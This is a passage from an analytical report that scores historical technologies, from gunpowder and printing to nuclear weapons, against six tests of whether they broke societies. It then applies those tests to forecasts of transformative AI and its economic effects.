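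A record set by a device doesn't count toward the breadth of its effect on society. AI Impacts estimates that a balloon in 1784 put the altitude record 1,032 years ahead of its earlier trend, and that Columbus's second voyage in 1493 put the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic 1,465 years ahead. AI Impacts doesn't include either among its ten clearest jumps. Despite the similar figures, ballooning left every society much as it was, while the Atlantic voyages led to the ruin of the Aztec and Inca empires.

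A change passes the size test if it is larger than any swing in the same measure over the previous several generations. The rise in life expectancy after 1800 passes easily, since by Muehlhauser's figures it was about seven times the usual range of variation.

A short record makes ordinary swings look smaller than they are. If a severe famine has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year, a fifty-year record has a 61 per cent chance of containing none (0.99^50). The next famine would then look unprecedented, even if people's grandparents had lived through one.

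It can also take decades to tell a large change from a small one. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb from inventions like the dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were installing it. Once nearly everyone had it, output per hour stayed higher but grew at its old rate. The dynamo kept prompting further improvements, such as new factory layouts, so its effect on growth lasted longer.

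Suppose each kind adds 0.25 percentage points a year to growth, but the first does so only for the 20 years it takes to spread, while the second continues for a century. The first adds about 5 per cent in total and the second about 28 per cent. During the first 20 years, nobody could use growth figures alone to tell which was which.

A change passes the speed test only if the loss was complete before the institution could have adjusted. A reasonable allowance for adjustment is one generation for a political order and roughly a working life for a trade.

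The result can depend on the starting date. Measuring from the date of the invention makes almost every technology look slow. The city of Zürich abolished the Mass 75 years after Gutenberg began printing but only eight years after Luther's protest in 1517. The protest is the fairer starting point, because before it the Church had lost nothing it needed to respond to.

The last of the six tests is irreversibility. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, adapt an earlier definition under which a change is irreversible if it has lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or damages something that has no working substitute. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available. A case passes if nobody could restore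 what the society lost, and fails if the old institution survives or returns, or if a substitute does the same job.

This test is easy to pass, so passing it means little on its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Many people think its layout is poor, but typists and manufacturers are now very unlikely to abandon it. A substitute may also serve only some of the original's purposes. The bastioned fortress replaced the castle as a defence against armies, but it was far too expensive for most lords to use against the king.

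### Tests of a forecast

None of these six tests can settle a claim about a break that has not happened. Readers can still judge a forecast by its mechanism, its treatment of obstacles and its dates.

A good forecast traces the steps from the technology to the loss of something the society depends on, and other people can check each step separately. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs meets this test because researchers could measure whether chlorine was destroying ozone. Douhet predicted that bombing would end a war quickly, but his forecast fails the test because he had almost no evidence that people would panic.

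The forecast should also estimate how much bottlenecks and defences would reduce the harm. Baldwin's warning about bombers fails this test because he assumed that fighter pilots would always have to search the sky for them.

A bottleneck can matter more than the technology itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple formula for a process with two necessary parts whose costs add together:

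1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole process, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its two parts. Suppose the parts use equal resources at first. Making one part ten times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a thousand times as efficient raises that figure to just under 2. Progress comes in a spurt and then stalls until someone improves the other part. Something similar happened in the British cotton industry, where machine-spun yarn created a shortage of weavers long before the power loom worked well.

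A forecast with a date passes if it also names a measure, so that anyone can later decide whether it came true. Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, which for a single event is:

(probability given − result)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. C. P. Snow was certain in 1960 that a nuclear bomb would go off within ten years, and he scores 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who had given it a 30 per cent chance would have scored 0.09. If a bomb had gone off, Snow would have scored 0 and the more cautious forecaster 0.49. A forecaster's skill is hard to judge from a single score, but an average over many predictions is good evidence of it.

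Forecasters need a clear measure, and this can lead them to ask questions that hardly matter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when machines would match human intelligence. The question judged this by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of a match by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that passing exams is a poor guide to whether a machine can do a professional's job.

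### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to make it clearer what people mean when they call AI "transformative". They define three levels and illustrate each with older technologies:

| Level | What changes | Earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life, usually with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
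| Radically transformative | Long-run measures of progress and well-being, or trends that seemed impossible to reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

All three levels require practically irreversible change. The middle level requires broader change than the narrow one, and the top level requires more of what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "extremity", which is close to size.

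These tests do not measure how quickly a technology spreads. Farming ranks at the top level even though it took thousands of years to spread, so a top ranking does not mean that a society had no time to adapt.

The levels also leave out both tests of cause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recognize this difficulty, and they find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced change at the top level. They think such changes came from groups of technologies, perhaps combined with other social factors. They add that AI might be an exception, because it is a method that leads to many technologies.

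Another limitation is that, for convenience, they mostly treat breadth and extremity as increasing together, though they accept that there may be exceptions. Weapons are the obvious exception, since a weapon can have an extreme effect but very few uses. Economists who look for broadly useful technologies tend to leave weapons out, so a list of technologies that raised productivity is a poor place to look for the ones that ended societies. Baily and colleagues list 16 examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and none is a weapon.

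Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by a technology's potential to cause change, because nobody can be sure of its effect in advance. This is sensible for planning, but it makes a classification hard to refute. If a supposedly transformative technology has changed little after thirty years, its supporters can still say that the potential is there, unless they specified at the start what measure should change and by what date.

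### The scores

The scores below are this report's own judgement. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive. For most cases, the last four tests describe what happened to the society, whatever the cause. For the steel axe, they apply to the collapse Sharp predicted.

| Technology and society | Comparison | Removal | Breadth | Size | Speed | Irreversibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
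| New infantry weapons, Bronze Age kingdoms | No | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Egypt defeated similar attackers, and drought may explain much of the collapse |
| Stirrup, Frankish society | No | No | ? | ? | No | ? | Other armies had stirrups without feudalism, and cavalry could charge without them |
| Gunpowder, European lords | ? | ? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Lords lost military independence over centuries, and royal taxes had begun to grow first |
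| Printing, the Church in German cities | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cities with presses were likelier to turn Protestant, but their councils and guilds survived |
| Farming, foraging peoples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | It changed nearly everything, but slowly and without a single discoverer |
| Steam engine, Britain | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Industry transformed Britain, but steam added little to output per worker before 1830 |
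| Power loom, handloom weavers | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One trade collapsed within a working life |
| Steel axe, Yir Yoront | No | No | No | ? | No | No | The predicted collapse of belief did not happen |
| Muskets, Māori tribes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Losses were enormous, but the tribes and their chiefs survived |
| Foreign ship and guns, Moriori | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The invaders depended on both, but the decision to conquer was theirs |
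| Steam warships, Tokugawa Japan | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The regime fell quickly, but it was already in financial trouble |
| Ocean-going ships, Aztecs and Incas | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ships brought conquerors and smallpox, but similar ships did not bring down West African states |
| Bombers, European states | No | No | No | No | No | No | Governments kept working under bombing |
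| Nuclear weapons, states that own them | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes | Yes | They changed how states threaten each other, but not how states govern |

No case passes all six tests. Farming, the Moriori, and the Aztecs and Incas each pass five, but none is a clean example of one discovery destroying a society. Farming took too long, and in the other two cases outsiders brought the technology and conquered the society.

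Adding up the passes would be a mistake because the tests don't matter equally. Failing the removal test defeats a claim about cause, even if the society changed as much as industrial Britain did. A question mark under comparison is much less damaging. Only farming, printing and muskets pass that test, and each reached many separate communities at different times, so historians have something to compare. A technology that destroyed a unique society might never pass, because there would be no similar society for comparison.

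Some scores depend on the thresholds. If the breadth test required two changes instead of three, gunpowder and printing would both pass it, though neither would pass all six tests. Gunpowder changed political authority and the use of force, and printing helped change belief and the Church's authority.

### The steel axe and nuclear weapons

The steel axe is hard to judge because the claim that it destroyed a society on Cape York could refer to either of two changes, but the claim fails for both. Sharp predicted a collapse of the people's beliefs, which survived. The loss of the hunting economy and political independence was a broad and lasting break, but most of it would have happened without steel axes, since the missions and cattle stations would still have come.

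The date of the observation matters too. Taylor found that men at Edward River still owned the axes a generation after the 1930s, when an observer might reasonably have thought that older men were losing control of them for good. The men at Edward River were mostly from neighbouring peoples, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a good reason to wait a generation before judging whether a change is irreversible.

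Nuclear weapons are hard to judge because their most important possible effect has not occurred. They clearly pass the test of speed, because governments rebuilt their military plans around them within about fifteen years. They also pass the test of irreversibility, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. A country can still give up its weapons, as South Africa did around 1990, but other states would have to allow for the possibility of it building them again.

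The bomb's explosive power was far outside earlier experience, but the test of size needs a measure of society, such as how often the leading powers fight each other. The United States and Russia have not fought a major war against each other in the 81 years since 1945. If such a war would have had a 2 per cent chance of starting each year without the bomb, the chance of a peace this long would have been 19 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, it would have been less than 4 per cent. The long peace is therefore weak evidence of a break if the yearly risk was 2 per cent, and fairly strong evidence if it was 4 per cent.

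The removal score is a question mark because Jervis and Mueller disagree about whether the peace depended on the bomb. Breadth is a "No" so far, but a large nuclear war could change it to a "Yes" in a day.

A forecast that a nuclear war would destroy the states that fought it does well on mechanism, since two bombs have already destroyed cities. It does reasonably well on defences, because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. It fails on dates, as Snow discovered, but a danger can be well understood even if nobody can predict when it will arrive.

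### The dispute over AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that new methods must become useful products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change, and that each step has its own speed limit. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI cannot overcome outside limits, such as regulation, by improving its own design. They concede in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve this kind of self-improvement.

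In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force institutions to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a rough test of the mechanism. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra researchers or computing power if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over a 16-point rise in the index, that is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably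 too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

AI's wider economic effects are still small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

On this evidence, AI does not yet meet the tests of breadth, size or speed, because the rapid progress has been in the systems' capabilities. Researchers cannot yet measure comparison, removal or irreversibility for whole societies. The forecast of rapid change meets the mechanism test, since researchers can measure each link. It partly meets the test of bottlenecks and defences. Cunningham and colleagues identify possible shortages of computing power, data and human labour, as well as political resistance, but cannot say how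 much each would slow progress.

Some of the predictions also lack dates. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That forecast is about a capability and could come true while most institutions stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but they set no deadline. They also say that the world in 2027 will be much like it was in 2025, but they give no way to measure the similarity.
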